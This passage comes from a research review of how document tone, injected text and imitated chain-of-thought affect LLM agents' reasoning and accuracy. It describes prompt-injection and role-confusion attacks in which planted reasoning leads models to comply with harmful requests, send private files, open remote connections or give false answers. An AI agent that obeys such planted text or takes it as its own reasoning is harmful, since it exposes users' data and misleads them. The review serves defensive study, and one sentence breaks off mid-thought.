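They also measured how much rewording a question changed the number of calls to the language model. If the original question took *c*<sub>0</sub> calls and the reworded one took *c*, the deviation is |*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>| / *c*<sub>0</sub>. Going from four calls to eight gives 1, and going from four to two gives 0.5. For the same QwQ-32B system, the average deviation was between 1.05 and 1.22 for every type of rewording. A decrease can't give a deviation above 1, so the number of calls must have more than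 doubled for some questions.

The measure ignores direction, however, so it doesn't show that rewording made the system work harder on average. Turning a question into a command produced a larger deviation (1.20) than misspelling it (1.05), although misspelling reduced accuracy more. Much of the deviation may therefore be random variation that would appear if the system ran the same question twice.

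Jang and colleagues also counted how often a system failed to search when it needed to. They call this overconfidence, and it closely matches haste. Spelling mistakes produced high rates of overconfidence, up to 9.4%, so ordinary typos can apparently cause some haste without an attacker.

### Sarcastic and persuasive passages

Changing the tone of the passages is closer to what Zhou and Wang did. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) replaced all the passages a model received with sarcastic versions meant to keep the facts. On Natural Questions, accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points across four models. Only Llama-2-70B lost more than one point, and Mistral-Large, the most recent of the larger models, improved slightly.

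When some of the sarcastic passages also contained false facts, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.9 points. The main results don't include a test of the same falsehoods in a neutral tone, so the falsehoods could account for the entire drop.

These small effects are consistent with Zhou and Wang's results for doubtful documents, which also barely changed accuracy but increased token use. Reichman and colleagues had no reason to count tokens, because their models read the passages once and could not search again. The sarcasm may also have been too mild to matter much. Human raters gave the rewritten passages an average of 3.2 out of 5 for how clearly they conveyed the intended emotion, across all the emotions tested.

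In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tried to counter the effect of sarcasm by having a model rewrite each passage in a neutral tone. The rewriting raised accuracy on sarcastic but true passages by an average of 2.8 points across four models, but it made almost no difference on the sets that included distorted facts.

Even the 2.8 points may overstate the benefit of removing sarcasm. The largest gain was 5.9 points, for Llama-2-70B. But in the 2024 paper, Llama-2-70B also gained 3.1 points when the rewriting model processed passages that were already neutral, so about half of its improvement may have come from the rewriting itself. The two Mistral models did slightly worse with the neutralised passages. A developer who rewrites every page to defend against style attacks should therefore measure the effect on clean pages too.

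Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which passage's answer a model would give when two passages conflicted. The passages came from real websites and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They tested each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour either the first or the second passage. A passage's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

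They then edited the passages and compared the edits with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, or making the text sound more objective or confident, had no effect or reduced the win rate. Making a passage look more relevant, for instance by opening with a statement that it was about the question, raised the win rate, as did adding one sentence that made the passage's position obvious.

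This suggests another explanation for Zhou and Wang's results with documents that sound certain. The phrase "straightforwardly this" in their printed example resembles a sentence that states a position, so the document might mislead an agent by appearing to answer the question directly. Stating the same answer in a plain voice would test this.

Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, and their result may not apply when there is only one claim to judge. Zhan and colleagues' agents judged single claims and rejected true ones about twice as often when the wording was hedged, although the numbers were small. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. So asking a model whether a page's tone has influenced it is probably unreliable.

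Tone can also carry over from a document into an answer without affecting the answer's accuracy. *TA-RAG* (2026), a paper on system design, argues that retrieved documents largely determine how a response sounds, and that instructions to use a different tone have difficulty overriding this effect. If so, hesitant wording in an agent's thoughts may show only that the agent has picked up the page's vocabulary.

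### Newer models and accidental variation

More capable models seem to be less sensitive to tone, but newer models are not always steadier. ChatGPT-4o, from 2024, was much steadier than GPT-5-nano, from 2025. The two models with large swings in that experiment are both small, cheap versions, which developers might well choose for an agent that makes many calls.

Using a larger model does not help with every kind of variation, either. In PopQA experiments by Cao and colleagues, hard-to-read questions caused a 22% loss for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a 16% loss for one with 72 billion. The loss from translated questions was about 33% for both. None of these studies appears to have tested a leading model from 2026.

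For a single question, accidental variation can be as large as the effect of an attack. Misspelling the questions lowered QwQ-32B's score by 12.8 points, while documents that sounded certain lowered the scores of Zhou and Wang's Qwen3-32B agents by 16 or 17 points on a different dataset. Harmless rewording changed the number of model calls by about the same percentage as a document written in a doubtful tone changed the number of tokens. But accidental variation can make a run longer or shorter, so its effects partly cancel out over many questions, whereas an attacker chooses whether to lengthen or shorten runs.

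The large accidental effects also come from the wording of the question, which the attacker does not control. When researchers rewrote every passage, changing only the tone and keeping the content true, accuracy changed by at most two points. Zhou and Wang report a loss about eight times as large from rewriting one document in five. Perhaps an agent's loop amplifies the effect of tone, or tone matters more when a model judges claims than when it answers questions. It is at least as likely that their rewriting changed more than the tone.

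Their doubled token counts are harder to compare, because none of the passage experiments let the model search again. Running each clean question several times, in a few different wordings, would show how much an agent's token use varies without an attack.

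## Reasoning made more assertive or cut short

To test whether a change in an agent's thoughts affects how much it checks, researchers can edit a model's reasoning partway through and let the model continue. Experiments in which a model reads a few passages and answers once can't show this.

### Rewriting a model's own reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of thought of nine open-weight reasoning models. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic puzzles, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text before the cut in one of seven ways. The same model then wrote eight continuations, for a total of about 2.9 million chains.

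The table lists the seven changes. The length column gives the median across the nine models, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column comes from a follow-up test on the logic puzzles, in which the researchers added the word "Wait" after the change. For chains cut at the 10% point, it gives the percentage-point rise in the share of puzzles that a model usually solved (in at least five of eight continuations).

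| Change to the reasoning | Change in length | Gain from adding "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| One correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | +158% | 3.2 |
| A wrong step | +16% | 0.9 |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 |
| The opening of a chain of thought on another topic | +35% | 20.5 |

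One of the maths problems asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. When a paragraph about the abolition of slavery appeared in the middle of its reasoning, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the paragraph had nothing to do with the problem, and went back to solving it.

The models usually recovered, and in most conditions they still got more than 90% of the maths problems right. EXAONE-Deep-32B, a Korean model, did worst, getting only 49% right when the opening of a chain of thought on another topic appeared near the start of its own. Recovery also took more reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's reasoning by between 53% and 665%.

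Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it was meant to be harmless. A Qwen model without long reasoning rewrote the chain so far, with instructions to preserve all the information. In the next table, the accuracy columns are for maths chains cut at the 10% point, and the length column averages over all five points. The comparison is a single correct step from another model, because it also interrupts the chain but leaves the earlier text unchanged.

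| Model | Accuracy after one correct step | Accuracy after paraphrase | Change in length after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | −61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | −35% |
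| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | −62% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | +238% |

Six of the nine models lost between 6 and 19 points, and the other three lost less than one point. Five of the six are "distilled" models, which learned to reason from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They may depend more on the style of that text than other models do, but nobody has tested this explanation.

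Von Recum and colleagues write that paraphrasing shortens reasoning. It did so in seven of their nine models, but the other two wrote so much more that the average change across all nine was a 28% increase. For Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the cause seems to have been stopping and restarting the model rather than the paraphrase, because its reasoning grew by at least 331% after each of the seven changes and grew least after paraphrasing. Llama-Nemotron-8B is a real exception, since it wrote 238% more after a paraphrase but only 9% more after a single correct step.

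The length figures exclude inserted text. For a paraphrase, that might mean everything before the cut, and this exclusion would account for some of the shortening. But von Recum and colleagues report reductions of about 60% in four models even when they paraphrased only the first tenth of the chain, and excluding that tenth could explain a reduction of about 10% at most.

For the distilled models, both reasoning length and accuracy fell. This resembles haste more closely than Zhou and Wang's results on FEVER do, since token use there fell by only 6% to 11%. QwQ-32B's reasoning, however, shrank by 44% with almost no loss of accuracy. Apparently, much of what it normally wrote on these problems was unnecessary checking, which the more assertive style removed. But it could already solve these problems, and the same cut might reduce accuracy on harder ones.

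### How much the loss of doubt explains

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of doubt. They had a language model label each of the 20 sentences after a change as doubtful or not. In unchanged reasoning, it labelled 15.3% of sentences doubtful. The share rose after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase, it was only 7.6%, close to the 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models seem to have continued in the paraphrase's more assertive style.

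Their printed example shows how the rewriting removed doubt. The original chain calls the two digits *a* and *b*, then includes the line "maybe there's a simpler way" and considers looking for one. The paraphrase replaces this with a decision to call the whole number *N* for simplicity. The facts are the same, but the paraphrase settles a question that gives a model continuing from the original a reason to compare two methods.

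The labelling prompt in this study defines "doubt" narrowly, as a sentence indicating that the earlier reasoning contains an error or irrelevant information. A remark that the last paragraph was about slavery counts, but "perhaps the bridge opened in 1931" probably doesn't. Much of the rise in doubt after a bad insertion therefore comes from sentences in which the model flags the insertion. The results are better evidence about self-correction than about hedges like those in Zhou and Wang's documents.

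The labels are also rough. The labelling model marked 12% of 200 sentences as doubtful even though the researchers had selected them as free of doubt, and the reported baseline was only 15.3%. The rate probably did fall by half after paraphrasing, since the same model did all the labelling, but the true rates could be much lower than the reported ones.

The harm may also come from content lost in paraphrasing. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals and judged 93% of the maths ones equivalent. The other 7% might explain part of a loss of 6 to 19 points, but probably not most of it, because the models still did well after worse errors. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 98.8% of the maths problems right after a deliberately wrong step and 81.3% after a paraphrase.

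A more serious difficulty is that a paraphrase changed every step so far, while the other changes affected only the latest one. After a wrong step, the model could still see its earlier reasoning in its own style, but a paraphrase left no sample of that style. The harm was greatest when the researchers rewrote the first tenth of the chain, so the amount of rewritten text doesn't seem to be the cause. With nine tenths rewritten, the same six models lost only 2 to 5 points, probably because they had little left to work out.

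Besides changing the level of doubt, the rewriting model replaced informal thinking aloud with something like a textbook solution. Textbook solutions are short, so a model that continued in that style would write less and check less even if the change in doubt had no effect. The difference in style is clear in the models' internal activations. Simple classifiers used these to detect paraphrased reasoning chains with up to 99.6% accuracy, which was higher than for most of the other changes.

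If a lack of doubt caused the harm, restoring some should repair it. The "Wait" test comes closest to testing this directly. Adding the word after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic puzzles the model usually solved by 3.0 points, and adding it after a late one raised the share by 0.2. The gain was 20.5 points when the model had just read the start of an unrelated chain of thought. "Wait" evidently helps a model notice that it is on the wrong topic, but it does much less for a chain that has become too assertive. A single word may be too little to restore a habit of checking. The test also lacked a comparison with a neutral word such as "So", which might also have helped a little.

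*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three of the same distilled models, prompting them to wait and think again or forcing them to write a minimum number of tokens. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of reasoning, and too much reasoning lowered it. Pushing a model towards doubt could therefore, in principle, cause errors as well as wasted reasoning.

Two further rewrites would show whether doubt itself matters. One would delete only the doubtful sentences and leave the rest of the chain in the model's own words. The other would paraphrase everything, as before, but keep the doubtful sentences. The "Wait" test added doubt to chains that contained no error, such as those with one correct step from another model, but von Recum and colleagues report only the change in puzzles solved for that test, not the change in reasoning length. Their results are therefore evidence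 about haste, but they don't show whether doubt alone causes over-verification, the other half of Zhou and Wang's hypothesis.

### From a model's own text to someone else's

This is weak evidence that an agent would imitate a page it retrieves. The paraphrase replaced all of the model's own earlier reasoning, and a model has good reason to continue its own text consistently. A retrieved page arrives as a search result, labelled as someone else's words, and the agent then writes its own thought. In Zhou and Wang's setup, the altered page was also only one of five.

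The experiment does support one part of the hypothesis. If a page's tone got into an agent's thoughts, it could plausibly stay there and change how much the agent checks. Two studies of how context affects a model's writing come closer than this experiment to testing whether the tone gets there at all.

In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol write the first four replies of a conversation, then had a different model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, continue it. The second model's replies moved towards the style of the first. Tian measured this with a classifier, which can usually identify which model wrote a text from its style. On average, the classifier's log odds that the first model had written the second model's replies rose by 6.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. Very low odds can stay low after such a rise, since one in a million would become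 about one in 1,500. The share of DeepSeek's replies that the classifier correctly identified as not Sonnet's fell from 97% to 72%.

To test whether style caused the shift, Tian had other models rewrite the earlier replies while keeping the content. Plain restatement reduced the shift by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the rewriting. When the rewrites imitated a third model, the new replies moved towards that model, whose odds rose about sevenfold. Two people checked the rewrites and found that 6% to 18% had lost important content. When Tian excluded unusually short rewrites, the rise was about threefold.

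The new models did more than copy phrases. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies had appeared earlier in the conversation, and masking those sequences made no difference. The effect was nearly as strong six turns later. By then the conversation contained several of the new model's own replies in the borrowed style, so the model may have been imitating itself. The same could happen to an agent, because each of its thoughts stays in its context.

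This is better evidence of imitation than the paraphrasing experiment because several of the models are from 2026 and because restyling the same content in different ways changed the result in the predicted direction. But the restyled text was still placed where the model's own earlier replies would be. Tian also measured which model a reply sounded like, and a model can take on another's formatting and phrasing without becoming more or less careful. Removing visual formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 63% of the shift when the new model was a cheaper one from the same company.

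Hedges on a page could enter an agent's reasoning through a simpler mechanism. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model becomes more likely to write any word it has just read, even an irrelevant one. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with and without other text in front. Putting "Asia" in front made "Asia" a more likely completion, and the same happened with words chosen at random, such as "Promotion". These words usually started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and could become 10 to 100 times more likely.

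In this way, a page full of "perhaps" and "unclear" could lower Zhou and Wang's self-confidence score without making the agent less certain. Niu and colleagues studied single words rather than tone, and used older models (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models). They found that false statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning plays some part. Switching off 3% to 10% of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words, removed most of the effect.

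### Telling a model to hurry

An attacker could also try to shorten an agent's reasoning by openly asking it to be quick, as Zhou and Wang did in a note.

OpenAI researchers tried this soon after the company released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in late 2024. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had found that the models were usually harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. For example, human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, although the three settings in between showed no clear trend.

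Zaremba and colleagues' "Think Less" attack gave the model 64 worked examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, along with a prompt that discouraged reasoning. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker might want the model to answer 42 to every question. On o1-mini, the attack greatly reduced the amount of reasoning and succeeded more often than the examples alone. It had much less effect on o1-preview, though the researchers caution that another prompt might have worked better.

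In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker's text could shorten the model's reasoning even though it sat in a marked section that the model was told to ignore. This is relevant to agents because they should treat retrieved pages with similar suspicion. But the attack used 64 examples, which is a much stronger intervention than a confident tone. It also had to suggest a wrong answer, so it shows that shortened reasoning makes a model easier to mislead, not that it produces errors by itself.

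Zaremba and colleagues point out that a defender can detect this attack because the model does unusually little reasoning. Detection would work less well against the kind of shortened reasoning Zhou and Wang describe on FEVER, where the token count fell so little that the drop could pass for ordinary variation.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted open-weight models partway through reasoning about maths and programming problems and inserted a message such as "Please answer faster". The models could then continue reasoning with no length limit. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on competition maths and hard programming problems.

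The paper attributes much of the loss to "panic", in which the model ends its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. It counts a response as panic when the model uses less than 1% of the tokens it has left, or under 300 if 30,000 remain. The paper is inconsistent about how much panic explains, giving up to 80% of the lost accuracy in one place and over 90% of new errors in another.

Panic was also uncommon in the only case where the paper's main text gives a rate. Qwen3-8B panicked on 3.8% of runs on competition maths when the message came 30% of the way through its reasoning. Panic could therefore lower its accuracy by at most 3.8 points, so the largest losses must have come from other models or other points in the reasoning. The rate rose to 13.1% when the researchers had the same model reason in terse notes. A model that already writes tersely may be easier to rush, which would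 fit the effect of paraphrasing on the distilled models.

Some models hardly responded to the message demanding speed. Mistral's Magistral-Small, for example, kept reasoning at about its usual length. When the message arrived 90% of the way through, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it because they discussed the request in their reasoning, so the message can cause slight over-verification.

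Wu and colleagues also inserted corrections to the problem, such as a change in the range of allowed scores. The models often doubted that the correction was genuine and carried on with the old version, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. Adding a short first-person statement that the update had come from the user and was verified solved this completely on the two easier maths sets. So confident wording can stop a model from checking, at least when it appears in the model's own voice. With the statement included, corrections worked slightly better inside the model's own reasoning than in a separate message from the user.

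Most of these tests inserted text directly into the model's reasoning, which a web page can't do. The request for speed was also meant to come from the user, and a model should answer faster when its user asks. Wu and colleagues leave multi-hop question answering to future work.

Urgency can also improve results. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and longer messages used up more of that time. Two GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also carried a countdown. Reminding them at each turn, without any numbers, that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency worked even better.

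The agents could negotiate well enough without the reminders. When they had a limited number of turns instead of minutes, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. The countdown reminders made them more willing to accept an offer, raising the odds of acceptance about sixfold while the offers were worth about the same as before.

Agents that held out for a better offer usually got nothing, so settling more readily did not mean skipping necessary checks. The agents reasoned about as much with the countdown as without it, averaging 67 tokens per message against 65. An agent can evidently become more willing to settle without reasoning less, and a monitor that only counted tokens would miss the change. A confidently worded page might have the same effect on an agent checking a claim, which would fit Zhou and Wang's FEVER results.

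How far this generalises is unclear. The wordless-of-numbers reminder was tested —

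## Outside text that imitates a model's own reasoning

Someone who writes a web page can imitate the style of an agent's chain of thought, even though they can't edit the chain of thought itself. If a model identifies its own reasoning partly by style, it may give such a page some of the trust it gives its own conclusions.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models do mistake outside text for their own reasoning, an error they call role confusion. Developers label everything a model reads by role, to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool such as a search engine, or the model's own reasoning. Each role has a different authority. A model should carry out a user's request, treat a search result only as information, and build on its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a text's role partly from its style,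 and that style can outweigh the label.

### Measuring which role a model assigns to a text

Ye and colleagues measured this with role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a text's role from a model's internal activations. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations could learn to detect style instead of the label, because text labeled as reasoning also sounds like reasoning. So they put each passage of general web text under five different labels. Since only the label changed, the classifier could learn only how the label affects the activations.

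They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. When they labelled the whole conversation as user input, the reasoning still scored 85% as "own reasoning" and only 2% as user input. The probes had learned only about labels but were responding to style, so style and labels must affect the activations in similar ways.

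These scores come from a single conversation. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four models, did not include reasoning. In that test, users' messages placed under the label for tool output still scored 76% to 88% as user input. The label had some effect, since the same kind of text had scored nearly 100% with gpt-oss-20b under the correct label.

A probe may detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't act on. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave the model the same command either as an order or as a note to summarise. A probe distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. In a separate task, they altered the activations along the direction that separates the roles. This changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases when they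 altered layers 18 to 22, but never when they altered layers 8 to 16, although the role was readable before layer 18.

Qwen evidently distinguished sentences given as orders from sentences given as just text to work with, even when the wording was identical. This complicates the claim by Ye and colleagues that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space". However, the user's own introduction to the sentence showed which it was, and that may be easier to follow than a label.

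### The same argument in a different style

The models' behavior is better evidence than the probe scores. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. On their own, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed, the average success rate was about 60%, ranging from 17% for the most resistant model to over 80% for the least resistant. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three Chinese companies.

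The researchers then had a language model reword each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it dropped for every model. They also removed some features of the style separately.

| What the rewording removed | Score as "own reasoning" | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
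| One two-word phrase common in the model's reasoning | 65% | 42% |
| Five such phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of the reasoning-like style | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single phrase also made a large difference. The paper presents these figures as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it reports a success rate of over 80% for that model. The 61% and 10% figures also match the paper's averages for all six models. The middle rows are therefore less certain than the overall drop.

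This is a cleaner test of style than most because Ye and colleagues also kept the style and replaced the argument with an absurd one, such as that the request was allowed because of the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. Changing the argument therefore lowered the success rate by three percentage points, compared with 51 for changing the style. The paper reports no separate check that the plain rewording kept the whole argument, but a small loss of content could hardly explain the 51-point drop when the content mattered so little. Zhou and Wang's fact-preserving rewrites have no matching test that changes the content and keeps the style.

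Every version of the passage in the experiment, including the plain one, stated that a forbidden request was allowed. Style affected whether the model accepted that claim. The experiment does not show that style can change an agent's behaviour without such a claim.

The style also differed from the kind Zhou and Wang studied. Ye and colleagues imitated a particular model's private reasoning, and a page can be full of hedges or certainty markers without resembling it. They also put the passages in the user's message, where requests normally appear.

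Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment in which an agent read a web page containing a planted command to send a private file to a stranger. Most models obeyed at most 2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26% of the time. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. But the added passage supplied a justification as well as a style, and Ye and colleagues report no agent test with a plainly worded version, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

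When a model accepts someone else's conclusion as its own, its behavior resembles haste, because it skips the scrutiny it would normally give to an outsider's claim. But Ye and colleagues measured whether attacks succeeded, not how much the models reasoned. A researcher could test for haste by taking an accurate page that answers half of a multi-hop question, writing it once in plain prose and once in the style of the agent's reasoning, and counting how many searches the agent runs after reading each version.

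The opposite failure may also occur, since gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-nano got stuck in endless reasoning on some requests. Ye and colleagues treated this as a technical problem and worked around it. They don't say how often it happened or whether the imitation reasoning caused it.

They come closest to a pure style attack in an appendix of speculative ideas, where they suggest that a product page's enthusiastic tone might make a model more enthusiastic too, and so more likely to recommend the product, even if the page gives no command. They did not test this.

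### How well role scores predict an attack's success

If role confusion causes these attacks to succeed, they should succeed more often when the model mistakes their text for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by how high they scored as the model's "own reasoning". The lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring group 90%. However, half of the attempts were plain rewordings, which tended to score low and fail, so this result partly repeats the earlier one.

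A test of 1,000 attacks against an agent avoids that problem by keeping the command's wording fixed and varying only the text around it, for instance by adding a claim that the command came from the user. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user input and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role claimed in the surrounding text.

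*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the probes to two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and measured how much planted commands resembled the developer's instructions. The score distinguished successful attacks from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.802, and failed attacks from harmless text with 0.631 and 0.757. This fits the idea of role confusion, but Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording or length may contribute to these results. A measure based on the models' attention did better on successful attacks, at 0.949 and 0.887, so role may not be the best predictor.

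Style and labels may not produce a single internal signal. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to resist either text whose content imitates another role or text with counterfeit labels. Training against one kind gave very little protection against the other. If both worked through the same signal, the protection would probably have transferred better, although the training may only have taught the model to recognise familiar attacks.

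### Matching the target model

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found that counterfeit labels can have a large effect on open-weight agents. They asked agents to summarise a business document containing planted text meant to make the agent either open a remote connection to an attacker's machine or tamper with a software project. Some versions of the text were written as reasoning and others as an ordinary request.

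Each cell in the table gives the success rate for the remote connection and then for the tampering, with 50 runs of each.

| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, with counterfeit labels | MiniMax-M2.5, without | GLM-5.2, with counterfeit labels | GLM-5.2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the target model's style | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Reasoning in the other model's style | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
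| Ordinary request | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

With counterfeit labels, MiniMax-M2.5 was much more vulnerable to text in its own style than to text in GLM-5.2's. The ordinary request failed in all 400 runs. The agents usually told the user about the ordinary request in their final answer, but MiniMax-M2.5 did not mention the labelled text written in its own style in about 70% of runs.

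The results of Illendula and colleagues don't fit well with their conclusion that models seem to recognise reasoning by its texture rather than its markers. Adding labels made the attack on MiniMax-M2.5 about five times as successful. Without labels, attacks in the model's own style succeeded in only one more run out of 50 than attacks in the other style on the first task, and four more on the second.

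The text in the target model's style came from that model's actual reasoning about the task, so it also contained the model's own plan, which may have been easier for the model to follow. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest swapping plans and styles to separate the two effects.

Another experiment in the study tested whether planted reasoning could make three other models reveal protected customer records. Labels raised the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash from 3.8% to 13.4% but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If the effects of style also vary this much between models, a page that expresses doubt and makes gpt-4.1 waste tokens might have little effect on another model.

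### False reasoning in a retrieved document

Attacks on question answering are closer to Zhou and Wang's setting because the agent's task is to find a fact. In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question in a searchable collection. Each argued for a false answer in a form resembling the target model's reasoning. The system retrieved five documents in a single search and then answered.

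The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO (a set of Bing queries). On HotpotQA, Qwen3 gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the questions and GLM-4.5 to 71%. The rates on Natural Questions were 71% for Qwen3 and 52% for GLM-4.5, and on MS MARCO they were 74% and 59%.

Song and colleagues compared their attack with four others on a standard Qwen model and a version trained to reason, both with seven billion parameters. Each percentage is the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

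| Planted document | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| False answer in one sentence | 32% | 24% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 34% | 25% |
| Instruction to ignore the other documents | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG, a passage of false information | 58% | 51% |
| False reasoning, first draft | 53% | 56% |
| False reasoning, after revision | 72% | 74% |

The paper's largest reported gain, 23 percentage points, compares the last row with PoisonedRAG on the reasoning model. Song and colleagues revised their own documents in response to the model's answers but did not revise PoisonedRAG's. Before revision, their documents did five points better than PoisonedRAG on the reasoning model and five points worse on the standard one. With samples of about this size, either gap could easily be due to chance.

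The first drafts do look better if we count only retrieved documents. On the reasoning model, 76% of the retrieved first drafts succeeded, against 52% for PoisonedRAG. However, the system retrieved only 74% of the first drafts, compared with 99% of the PoisonedRAG documents, so the retrieved first drafts may have had easier questions.

The instruction to ignore other documents was half as successful on the reasoning model as on the other model, while the first drafts worked about equally well on both. This suggests that training a model to reason may protect it from crude commands but not from text that looks like reasoning.

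None of these comparisons isolates the effect of style, because every document supported a false answer and no condition presented the same false argument in plain prose. Ye and colleagues did include a plain version of their harmful requests. Song and colleagues leave the study of agents that search repeatedly to future work.

### Diverting a chain of searches

*KidnapRAG* does test such agents. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted several documents that led an agent from one irrelevant search to the next and finally told it what to answer. They tested ReAct and WebThinker, an agent design for reasoning models, on 100 questions from each of the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They also ran seven earlier attacks with the same number of planted documents per search.

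The table gives the HotpotQA results. Exact match here is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, so it is more lenient than the usual version. The figures for earlier attacks come from whichever of the seven did best on that measure.

| Agent and model | Exact match, clean | Exact match, KidnapRAG | Exact match, best earlier attack | Attacker's answer, KidnapRAG | Attacker's answer, best earlier attack |
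|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 39% | 35% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 64% | 16% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 51% | 4% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 23% | 9% |

KidnapRAG's advantage over earlier attacks was small in the first row and large in two others. Across the three datasets, it produced the attacker's answer significantly more often than the strongest earlier attack in nine of 12 comparisons.

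Choi and colleagues also removed the final document, which contained the attacker's answer. The agents then never gave that answer, but exact match for ReAct with Qwen still fell from 0.68 to 0.24. Irrelevant searches alone were enough to ruin most of its correct answers. WebThinker with QwQ recovered much better, and its score fell only from 0.71 to 0.61.

The extra searches were unrelated to the question and the answers got worse, so this is not over-verification. The result also reveals little about the effect of tone, because the planted documents contained false claims that something was wrong with the question and explicit instructions on what to search for next. The attack planted five documents for each search, enough to fill all five results that WebThinker read, while Zhou and Wang altered one document in five.

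The order in which the agent read the documents also mattered. When Choi and colleagues merged the sequence into one document, ReAct with Qwen gave the attacker's answer 12% of the time, down from 39%. In one published trace of an earlier attack, the agent noticed that a planted document conflicted with other information and returned to the original question. A single doubtful page might lose its influence the same way, unless later searches keep returning it.

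## Puzzles and tools that lengthen reasoning without changing the answer

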